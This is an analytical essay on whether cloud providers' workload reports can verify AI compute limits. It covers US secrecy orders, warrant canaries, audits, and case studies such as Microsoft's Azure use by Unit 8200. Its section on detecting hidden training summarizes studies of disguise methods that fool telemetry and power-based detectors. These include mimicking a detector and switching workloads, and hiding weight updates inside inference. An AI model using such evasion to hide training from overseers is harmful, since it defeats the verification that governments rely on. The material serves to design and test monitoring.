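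Companies must therefore still comply. Some lawmakers worried that companies would go to court and stop helping in the meantime, but McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Yahoo's case supports that expectation, because the directives remained binding even though the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, before either court ruled.

In November, supporters were trying to renew section 702 through the annual defense bill, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden and others oppose a renewal without major reforms. If they block renewal past March, the government will lose its section 702 power but keep its subpoenas and warrants.

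### Keeping silent

Investigators who use the Stored Communications Act can ask a judge for a secrecy order, which forbids the company to tell "any other person" that the warrant, subpoena or court order exists. The judge must grant it if there is reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to tampering with evidence or witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation. The order can last as long as the judge thinks appropriate.

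Malaysia's trade ministry is plainly another person, and Amazon's manager in Johor arguably is too, if she had no part in answering the demand. In that case, she could not disclose the demand because the order would keep her from knowing about it.

Microsoft sued over these orders in 2016. It said the government had imposed secrecy on 2,576 demands in 18 months, and that 1,752 of the orders had no end date. The Justice Department answered with a policy limiting most orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) pointed out that the department had adopted the policy at its own discretion and could still seek longer or indefinite orders in "extraordinary circumstances".

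A company that misses a deadline while contesting an order can face a large fine. In January 2023, prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for Donald Trump's account and an order not to tell him about it for 180 days. Twitter wanted a ruling on the secrecy order before it handed over any data. It produced the data three days late, and a judge fined it $350,000.

The FBI can also impose secrecy without first asking a judge, by sending a national security letter. It can use these letters in terrorism and espionage investigations to obtain billing and similar records, but not the content of messages. A senior FBI official can forbid the recipient to mention the letter by certifying that disclosure might cause one of four harms. One is "interference with diplomatic relations", which would be easy to assert if a company wanted to tell Malaysia or China. If the company objects, the government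 must justify the secrecy to a court.

It is less clear whether the FBI could use a national security letter to get chip-rental records. The statute covers providers of electronic communication services and does not mention remote computing services, so it might cover Amazon's email product but not its H100 rentals. The CLOUD Act's rule on records held abroad seems to apply to these letters too, because it covers the chapter of federal law that authorizes them.

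Such secrecy can mislead people without anyone lying. In 2014 a congressional staffer told a lawyer for Cloudflare, an American internet company, that the FBI could not lawfully send the company a national security letter, and read out the statute to prove it. Cloudflare had received one the year before, but the lawyer could not say so until the FBI lifted the restriction. If Malaysia's trade ministry asked Amazon a question based on a similar mistake, Amazon might also be unable to correct it.

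### Giving technical help

A section 702 directive can require more than files. The 2022 directive required "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the surveillance, provided in a way that would keep the surveillance secret. The company that received the directive asked the surveillance court to set it aside or modify it, and won.

The company accepted that it was a covered provider for some of its services but not for others. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered the disputed service separately and found that it did not give users the ability to send or receive communications. A higher court upheld the decision in 2023. The published opinion hides the company's name and what it sells, but the New York Times identified it as a data center for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute.

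Congress then changed the law in April 2024. The definition of a provider in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The Brennan Center thought the new wording was deliberately far broader than the 2022 case required. The Record, an American cybersecurity news site, reported that the Justice Department had promised to apply it only to the type of provider in that case, but the statute contains no such limit.

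The wider definition matters little for Amazon and Microsoft, since the older one already named remote computing services. It matters more for other companies, such as an American firm that owns a data center building or maintains its servers. A 2026 Senate bill listed by Bill Sponsor would repeal the wider definition, require the surveillance court to supervise demands for technical help, and extend section 702 for four years.

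Yahoo's later history suggests that technical help can include writing new software. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its users' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. Yahoo's security team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The company's security chief resigned. The New York Times later reported that a judge of the surveillance court had ordered the search, which looked for a digital signature linked to a terrorist organization. If so, the search rested on a part of FISA other than section 702.

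Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". That statement was in the present tense, so it would have been true if Yahoo had already removed the software. The security team's surprise is more troubling for a verifier, because if the people responsible for protecting Yahoo's systems did not know about the program, the person who signs a workload report might not know about a similar one.

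In criminal cases the government has tried to get technical help through the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued that the order was too burdensome and unlawfully forced it to express something it did not believe, because it would have to write the code and sign it as genuine Apple software. The FBI then found another way into the phone and the government withdrew its request, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

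These powers do not seem to let an agency make Amazon alter its usage logs, because a directive has to serve the collection of foreign intelligence, and changing a record that Malaysia will read does not collect any. The government could argue that the change was necessary to keep the surveillance secret. That argument seems weak, particularly before a court that read the statute narrowly in 2022, but outsiders might never learn that the government had made it.

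### Stating a falsehood

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to express things they do not believe. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his license plate. Governments can require companies to print health warnings and other factual statements largely because the statements are accurate and uncontroversial, a reason that would not justify an order to publish a lie.

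Some companies have tried to reveal secret orders indirectly through a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has received no such order. The company stops publishing the statement when it receives one. The government can make the company keep quiet about the order, but to keep the statement in place it would have to make the company publish something false.

In January 2015 the online forum Reddit said it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. Its next annual report omitted the statement. When users asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman said, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other." Most readers concluded that Reddit had received a secret order. But other statements of this kind, known as warrant canaries, have changed or disappeared because somebody forgot to update a web page, and a coalition of digital rights groups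 that tracked them gave up in 2016.

No US court is known to have ruled on whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary. The closest case is *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Twitter wanted to publish how many national security letters and FISA orders it had received in the second half of 2013, including "zero" for any kind it had not received. The law allows companies bound to secrecy to publish these numbers only in broad ranges, starting at zero. A company that received one FISA order for content and no national security letters might have to report "0–499" for both.

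The court applied its strictest test for restrictions on speech, and the government still won. The judges relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. They accepted that exact figures would show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching and which were safe to use. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous". The Supreme Court declined to hear Twitter's appeal.

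The ruling weakens warrant canaries, but it doesn't settle whether courts would compel a company to lie, because Twitter was only required to leave out a true statement. The FBI offered to let Twitter say that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. A company that has never received a secret demand has no duty of secrecy and can still say that it has received none. The largest cloud companies can't truthfully say this, because they have received many.

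A verifier could ask Amazon for a narrower canary, such as a monthly statement that no secret order had affected its report on the Johor data center. This would be much more useful to Malaysia than a count for the whole company, but for the same reason the US government would have a stronger case for banning it. The court let the government keep Twitter's worldwide figures secret, and a statement about one data center would reveal far more.

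The compelled-speech argument may also be weaker abroad. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely affiliated with American ones. If Amazon's Malaysian subsidiary signed the report, it might have no constitutional right to refuse to lie. The American parent could still object to an order that made it dictate the lie, but Malaysia would probably be safer if the parent signed as well.

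### An alleged secret signal to Israel

At least one government reportedly tried to get around American secrecy orders by contract. In 2021 Israel hired Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. A Guardian investigation, *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), reported that the companies had agreed to warn Israel secretly when they gave its data to foreign courts or investigators.

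The company was supposed to give the warning by paying the Israeli government a sum based on the telephone dialing code of the country that had obtained the data. A payment of 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1), and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). If the secrecy order was too strict even for that, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. The reporters had Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the version of the story published by the Indian news site The Wire.

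Google said it was categorically wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty of confidentiality, and Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it made companies break the law baseless. All three denied lawbreaking, which is not quite the same as denying that the contract contains the clause. No such payment has come to light.

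If the reports are right, Israel's officials saw little value in an ordinary promise of notification, because such promises do not apply when the law prohibits disclosure. Their solution, a coded payment, looks legally fragile because it reveals that an order exists, which is what the order forbids. An American judge would be unlikely to care that the message was a number. Few other governments could get such a clause, and China certainly could not. The clause would also be of little use for workload reports, because it covers demands for Israel's own data, not what other customers are running.

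### Gaps in a workload report

Most of these secrecy powers would hide only part of a workload report. A secrecy order under the Stored Communications Act stops a company from disclosing the FBI's demand, but not from reporting the customer it concerns. If the FBI asked Amazon about a customer renting 800 chips, Amazon would already know about the rental and could include it in its report to Malaysia as usual.

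The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in Twitter's case when it discussed a 1990 Supreme Court decision about a Florida law that barred grand jury witnesses from revealing their testimony. The Supreme Court held that Florida could not permanently stop a witness from repeating what he had known before he testified, but it left in place the part of the law that stopped him from revealing another witness's testimony. By that reasoning, Amazon's own billing records would be much harder to suppress than the fact that the FBI had asked for them.

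A directive under section 702 could go further, because the company has to protect the secrecy of the surveillance as a whole. If an entry in the report might lead Malaysian officials to question the customer and scare it off, the US government could argue that Amazon should leave the entry out. But section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans, wherever they are, so it would be poorly suited to hiding an American developer that is training a barred model, which is what China would most want to find.

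The laws on classified information are better suited to keeping facts out of a report. If the Pentagon or a contractor ran a classified training job in one of Amazon's data centers, Amazon's staff could not lawfully describe it to a foreign government, and no agency would need to serve an order. The secrecy would cover the job itself, including who the customer was and perhaps how many chips it used. This is plausible, since Amazon agreed in 2024 to build three top-secret data centers in Australia for the Australian government. A treaty could list such sites as exempt, so China would at least know where the gaps were.

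Washington could also forbid the reports openly. It can act quickly when it cites national security, as it did with the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. A ban on sending workload data to Beijing would leave China without reports but would not deceive anyone.

The damage from a hidden omission depends on what the form asks for. Suppose the Johor data center has 12,000 H100s. If Amazon lists only the customers it considers risky, it can leave one out and the report will still look complete. If it has to account for every chip and its entries add up to 11,200, the ministry can see that 800 are missing. The pressure to lie would be greatest if a company had to certify that "no barred training took place." A company that knew about a secret violation would have to either sign a false statement or refuse to sign, and refusing would reveal the secret.

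A visible gap is useful evidence only if innocent gaps are rare. Suppose the neutral state again starts with a 20 percent chance of a violation, and that half of all violations leave a gap. If 5 percent of innocent reports have gaps too, the chance of a violation after the state sees one is:

0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71 percent

If 40 percent of innocent reports have gaps, the figure falls to 24 percent. A government that wanted to protect its secrets would therefore encourage companies to routinely leave things out of their reports, much as every range for reporting national security demands starts at zero.

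A company under US orders would still probably omit information from a report rather than falsify it. The statutes require silence, and a careful lawyer would advise the company to do no more than that. Section 702 protects companies from US lawsuits for obeying a directive, but not from prosecution in Malaysia. Someone would also have to knowingly write the false entry.

However, the government can ask a company to lie without ordering it to. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Its customers thought they were buying from a neutral country, but the two agencies had weakened many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The CIA kept the company until 2018. None of this required a court order, so company lawyers had no order to contest, and a warrant canary would not have revealed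 the arrangement.

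## Whether the company knows what runs on its machines

A cloud company could mislead a foreign government without anyone at the company knowing the truth, whereas Crypto AG's secret owners knew what was wrong with its machines. For example, a customer could train a barred model in Amazon's Johor data center and tell Amazon that it was running a chatbot. If Amazon repeated that claim to a government, its engineers and salespeople could not expose the claim as false because they would not know that it was.

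### What a cloud company sees

The idea of using cloud companies to check on AI developers comes largely from Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compared the companies to banks, which verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. From interviews and published privacy policies, they worked out what providers already record and how easily a customer could falsify it:

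| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
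| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | The provider has nothing to check |

To catch customers using false names, providers could borrow the checks banks make on risky clients, as Heim and colleagues suggested. These can include commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns a company. That would be too expensive for every customer with a website, but providers could do it for the few that rent 10,000 chips.

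The last row is harder to change, because customers pay for confidentiality. Starting with the H100, Nvidia's data center chips can also process data inside a protected area that the provider's own administrators cannot read. Amazon could host such a job for months and know only its size and what can be observed from outside the protected area.

When a cloud company rents chips to a reseller, it can't see who the reseller's customers are or what code they run. Suppose a firm in Kuala Lumpur rents 2,000 H100s from Amazon and rents them out again to twenty developers. Amazon can measure the chips' power use and traffic, but it bills only the firm. BIS requires companies to check whether their customers have Chinese parent companies, but Amazon would have to get the twenty developers' names from the reseller, which may not want to share them with its supplier.

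A company that leases out a whole cluster sees even less if the tenant runs its own scheduling and monitoring software. It may know little more than how much electricity the building uses. Hyperscalers can be either the lessor or the tenant. Microsoft, for example, accounted for 62 percent of the 2024 revenue of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. If CoreWeave had reported on its customers that year, it would have listed Microsoft for most of its business, and only Microsoft could have said whose jobs were running. A foreign government would therefore need to know which company held which records before it could tell whether a report was complete.

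### What the bill reveals

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, and a company can use them to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed, they perform:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

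That is about three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The provider can report this figure without reading any of the customer's data.

The 40 percent is an assumption, because the bill shows how long the customer had the chips but not how much of their capacity it used. At full speed, they would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 is also twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to 1.5 × 10²⁶, about five times the likely figure. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁶, this customer would probably be well below it, but the bill alone could not prove that.

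The ceiling is most useful for ruling out small customers. Anyone who rented fewer than about 650 H100s over the same 90 days could not have reached 10²⁵ operations on them, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. A provider could rule out most of its customers this way and concentrate on the few that remain.

For those few, the total cannot show how many models the customer trained. The 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could be one large run, or four runs of about 7.7 × 10²⁴, each below the EU's threshold. The customer could also have trained nothing and used the machines for the whole 90 days to answer users' questions, and Amazon's bill would be the same in every case.

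Traffic records would narrow this down. If all 10,000 chips exchange data in step, they are probably working on one job. Four separate jobs would show up as four groups of chips. But the records could look much the same whether a customer trained three models one after another, for 30 days each, or trained one model for 90 days and paused twice.

A customer can also spread a training run over several companies. If it rents 3,000 H100s each from Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 90 days, each company calculates about 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of peak, just below 10²⁵, though the total is 2.8 × 10²⁵. The customer could rent from them in turn, copying the partly trained model from one to the next, since training across all three companies' networks at once would be slow. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to standardize and combine their reports for this reason. A foreign government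 that received all three reports could add up the figures, provided the customer had used the same name with each company.

### Telling training from other work

A company has to look at physical signs to tell what the chips were doing. When a model trains on text, the chips first run the text through it (the forward pass), then work out how each of its internal numbers, or weights, should change (the backward pass), and finally update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together and stop to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. When a model answers questions, the chips run only the forward pass, and requests arrive at irregular times.

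Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognize large training runs from such signs. Three papers from 2026 tested how well this works on ordinary jobs and on jobs that their owners had disguised.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguishes machine-learning training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari developed the program using readings taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. It was 98.2 percent accurate and mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training.

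They then spent five rounds trying to fool the detector. In the last round, the evader could study the detector's inner workings. One trick was to run a copy of the detector alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy flagged the training. Against new tricks of this kind, the improved detector caught only 43 to 87 percent of cases. It caught at least 99.6 percent of jobs spread over several chips, which is encouraging because nobody trains a very large model on one chip. However, their largest test machines had eight chips, while very large models are trained on thousands.

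This method suits a cloud company watching a customer better than a government watching the company, because whoever controls the software that reads the chips can forge the readings. Even the cloud company may have difficulty, since on many rented machines the customer installs the chip's driver and could tamper with its readings. The company would need to take readings through the server's separate management system instead.

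Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second, so they did not rely on the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to their program. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip draws less power because it is waiting for its memory.

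Mixing small weight updates into long stretches of inference was the hardest disguise to detect. Their program caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time without earlier examples of it, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power. All four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

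A meter on the cable into the building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that it could catch at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. One disguise, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate.

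In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model, so using it would increase the customer's bill. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the same penalty applied to a run of that size, the customer would need 56 to 107 days, and the provider would have more chip-hours to ask about.

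These results are weaker evidence than those from real chips, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data center. Their method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so it would also flag another job with the same rhythm.

False alarms are a problem for the chip readings too. If a data center had 1,000 customers who only ran finished models, a detector that was wrong 3 percent of the time would wrongly flag about 30 of them. The company could clear most of those by checking their bills, because few would have rented enough chips for a large training run. It could then question the rest.

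It would still have to decide what counts as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as developers gain more from fine-tuning and from letting models compute longer before answering. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and then learns from how they score. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers, so an honest customer's job could resemble the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Power meters also can't distinguish a permitted model from a barred one of the same size.

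Even so, better detection could make a company's reports much more informative. If an honest company noticed half of violations, its clean report would lower the neutral state's estimate from 20 percent to 11 percent. If it noticed 95 percent, the estimate would fall to about 1.2 percent. The companies already have some of the information they would need. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure data centers, made for energy planning, which found that inference used less power than training. But somebody has to check such records for violations, and Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows how easily a company can fail to do so.

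### Unit 8200 on Azure

In early 2025, journalists and Microsoft employees asked whether the Israeli military used the company's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) answered on May 15 that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find more facts. It said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people there. They also found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

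Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work on clouds run by other companies. Both kinds of activity were outside Azure, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had a good view of what happened on its own machines.

On August 6, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. It described a separate, customized area of Azure that took in millions of calls a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the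 Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

Microsoft told the newspaper that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. This is plausible as far as the storage records go, because, like records of chip-hours, they show how much a customer used but not what for. At a common audio quality of 128 kilobits per second, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of phone calls, but it could also hold satellite images or office backups.

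Nine days after the article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On September 25, Brad Smith announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the services that a unit of the ministry used.

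The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. The first review had also examined documents but found nothing wrong. Microsoft has not explained in detail why the second did better. The most likely reason is that the Guardian had told the investigators which customer, country and service to look at. Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records, which providers do all the time, and actively checking them. Microsoft had kept the relevant records, but it apparently did not check them closely enough until outsiders made a specific accusation.

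Smith acknowledged the newspaper's help and wrote that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company "could not access" because of its promises to customers. A government that relied on cloud companies' reports would similarly want a way to hear from a customer's staff and to ask the company about what they said.

Microsoft also deserves some credit. Within 50 days of the article, it had publicly confirmed parts of a story that contradicted its own May statement and cut off services to a military customer. The problem seems to have been more that Microsoft didn't know what was running on its machines than that it was dishonest. But it acted under heavy public pressure, and the leaked documents show that someone at the company knew at least how much data there was.

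The confirmation was also limited. Nobody looked at the files, so Microsoft could not say whether they contained phone calls or whether the calls had helped select targets. The customer also had time to react. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the country after its first article, and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. A developer who learned of an inquiry could move a half-finished model far more easily, since even a very large model takes up only a few terabytes.

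In some respects, Unit 8200's use was harder for Microsoft to detect than a training run would be. Training on 10,000 chips produces a pattern of power use that a meter can pick up, while storing recordings does not. Unit 8200 was also a government customer with a special arrangement, so Microsoft's sales staff had commercial reasons not to ask too many questions, though they would have similar reasons with a developer who rented 10,000 chips.

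In May 2026, the head of Microsoft Israel left the company after an internal investigation, and several governance managers reportedly left too. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had been looking into whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the defense ministry used its systems, according to The Decoder. Microsoft temporarily put Microsoft France in charge of the Israeli business.

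Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of how it applies its policies, more guidance for staff and a way for them to raise concerns anonymously. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel.

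Microsoft also said it was reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It did not say what had gone wrong, but clearances could easily prevent headquarters from learning how customers use its machines. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer was doing on Azure but be forbidden by Israeli law to tell anyone in the United States. If the Emirati military trained a barred model in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's local staff could be in the same position.

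## What an independent auditor would need

A government that can't rely on what a cloud company's managers know, or are free to say, could ask for somebody else to look. Take the neutral state's example again, in which 80 of every 98 clean reports are honest and 18 are false. If an auditor exposes 95 percent of the false reports and never accuses an honest company, 0.9 of them remain:

0.9 ÷ (80 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 percent

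The chance that a clean report is false was 18.4 percent without the auditor. But suppose somebody can silence half of the auditor's findings. Only 8.55 false reports then come to light, and 9.45 remain:

9.45 ÷ (80 + 9.45) ≈ 10.6 percent

A much less capable auditor, who caught only half of the false reports but could always publish, would do slightly better, at 10.1 percent, so the auditor's freedom to publish matters as much as its skill.

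### Declaring and checking

Nuclear inspection is the best-known model for this kind of audit. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their declarations. The plant operator does most of the labor, weighing the material and keeping the books. Inspectors compare the books with what is in the building, measure some of the items themselves, and use seals and cameras between visits. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, should equal zero apart from measurement error.

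A cloud company could declare chip-hours in the same way. If Amazon's data center in Johor has 12,000 H100s, they provide 8.64 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose Amazon declares that customers rented 7.6 million, that it used 600,000 itself, and that repairs and idle time accounted for 300,000. That leaves 140,000 chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to about 194 chips running all month. The auditor would count the chips, check the largest entries, and ask about the gap.

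A well-known weakness of the model is that inspectors can miss what nobody has declared. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly visited places that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency later won wider inspection rights in countries that signed an additional agreement. An auditor of data centers would also need a way to find undeclared chips. The shipment reports that BIS now collects would be a good start, if BIS were willing to share them.

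### Who appoints and pays the auditor

A company that needs an audit usually picks the auditor and pays the bill. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company does neither. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where the most polluting factories had to submit an audit every year. The rules looked strict. An auditor could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

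The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

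Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

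These results give a rough estimate of the share of violations such auditors hide. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings actually broke the limit, and auditors reported about 65 percent of those violations (29 percentage points) as compliant. Under the new system, they hid about 14 percent of violations. The neutral state's 18.4 percent would fall only to 12.8 percent if data center auditors behaved like those under the old system, and to 3.1 percent if they behaved like those under the new one.

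A smokestack is easier to check than a data center because a second engineer can measure its emissions again ten days later, while a finished training run leaves only records. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of their changes to the audit system together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. A government copying the system would therefore be wise to copy all of it. The cloud companies could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat one inspection in five.

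When the US government buys cloud services, its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) relies partly on private assessors whom the cloud company hires and pays. ProPublica reported that Microsoft used one of them, Kratos, for both its initial federal approvals and its annual assessments afterwards. Kratos therefore had repeat business to lose.

FedRAMP knew that assessors might be reluctant to criticize their clients, and encouraged them to pass on bad news in confidence. In 2020 Kratos and another assessor, Coalfire, confidentially passed on bad news about GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had found it "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Both still recommended the product, according to a later ProPublica article.

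Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings. The agency that houses FedRAMP said the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. The former reviewer's account is anonymous, but FedRAMP probably would not have needed a private channel if assessors had felt free to put everything in their reports.

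### Access to buildings, records and staff

FedRAMP's own reviewers also struggled to examine GCC High. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still lacked diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted the data. Britain was able to examine Huawei much more thoroughly, under an arrangement that seems at first to break the rule about pay.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to test equipment that the Chinese company sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the center and employed its staff. In 2013, a parliamentary committee recommended replacing the staff with employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the national security adviser concluded that the staff should remain Huawei employees because that gave them full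 access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders.

Britain controlled the center in other ways. GCHQ took charge of choosing its senior staff, and permanent employees needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 the head of the government's cyber security agency chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the center operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

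An auditor can apparently take a company's money and stay honest, as long as the company doesn't choose the people in charge of the audit. Huawei's own employees at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) wrote some very unflattering reports about Huawei. In 2018 the center, with a staff of 38, reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) had concluded that Britain had dealt with the risks, but its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) gave only "limited assurance". Britain's cyber security agency blamed bad engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible.

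The center could not confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so disorderly that the engineers in Banbury struggled to reproduce the software. By the end of 2020, ten years after the center opened, Huawei had shown a satisfactory match between the two for eight versions of its products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). An auditor who inspected the program that counts chip-hours in Johor would face the same difficulty, because Amazon might be running a different version.

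Huawei could also slow the center down without refusing its requests. In 2020 it filled six of nine hardware requests late, though the board thought this had done no harm. A contractual dispute also limited which products the British government could have the center test. The board objected to that much more strongly, and rightly so, since a company that can influence what an auditor examines can keep problems out of the auditor's report.

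China has let American inspectors examine audit firms on its territory. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, but for more than a decade it could not fully inspect the ones in China. On August 26, 2022, it signed a protocol with two Chinese authorities. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes the protocol as the board's most detailed agreement with China up to then.

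The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn and announced in December that it had complete access. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it had chosen which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, seen complete working papers, kept the information it needed, and interviewed everyone involved. A data center auditor would need much the same powers. It would also need to arrive unannounced, since a customer can move a half-trained model in hours.

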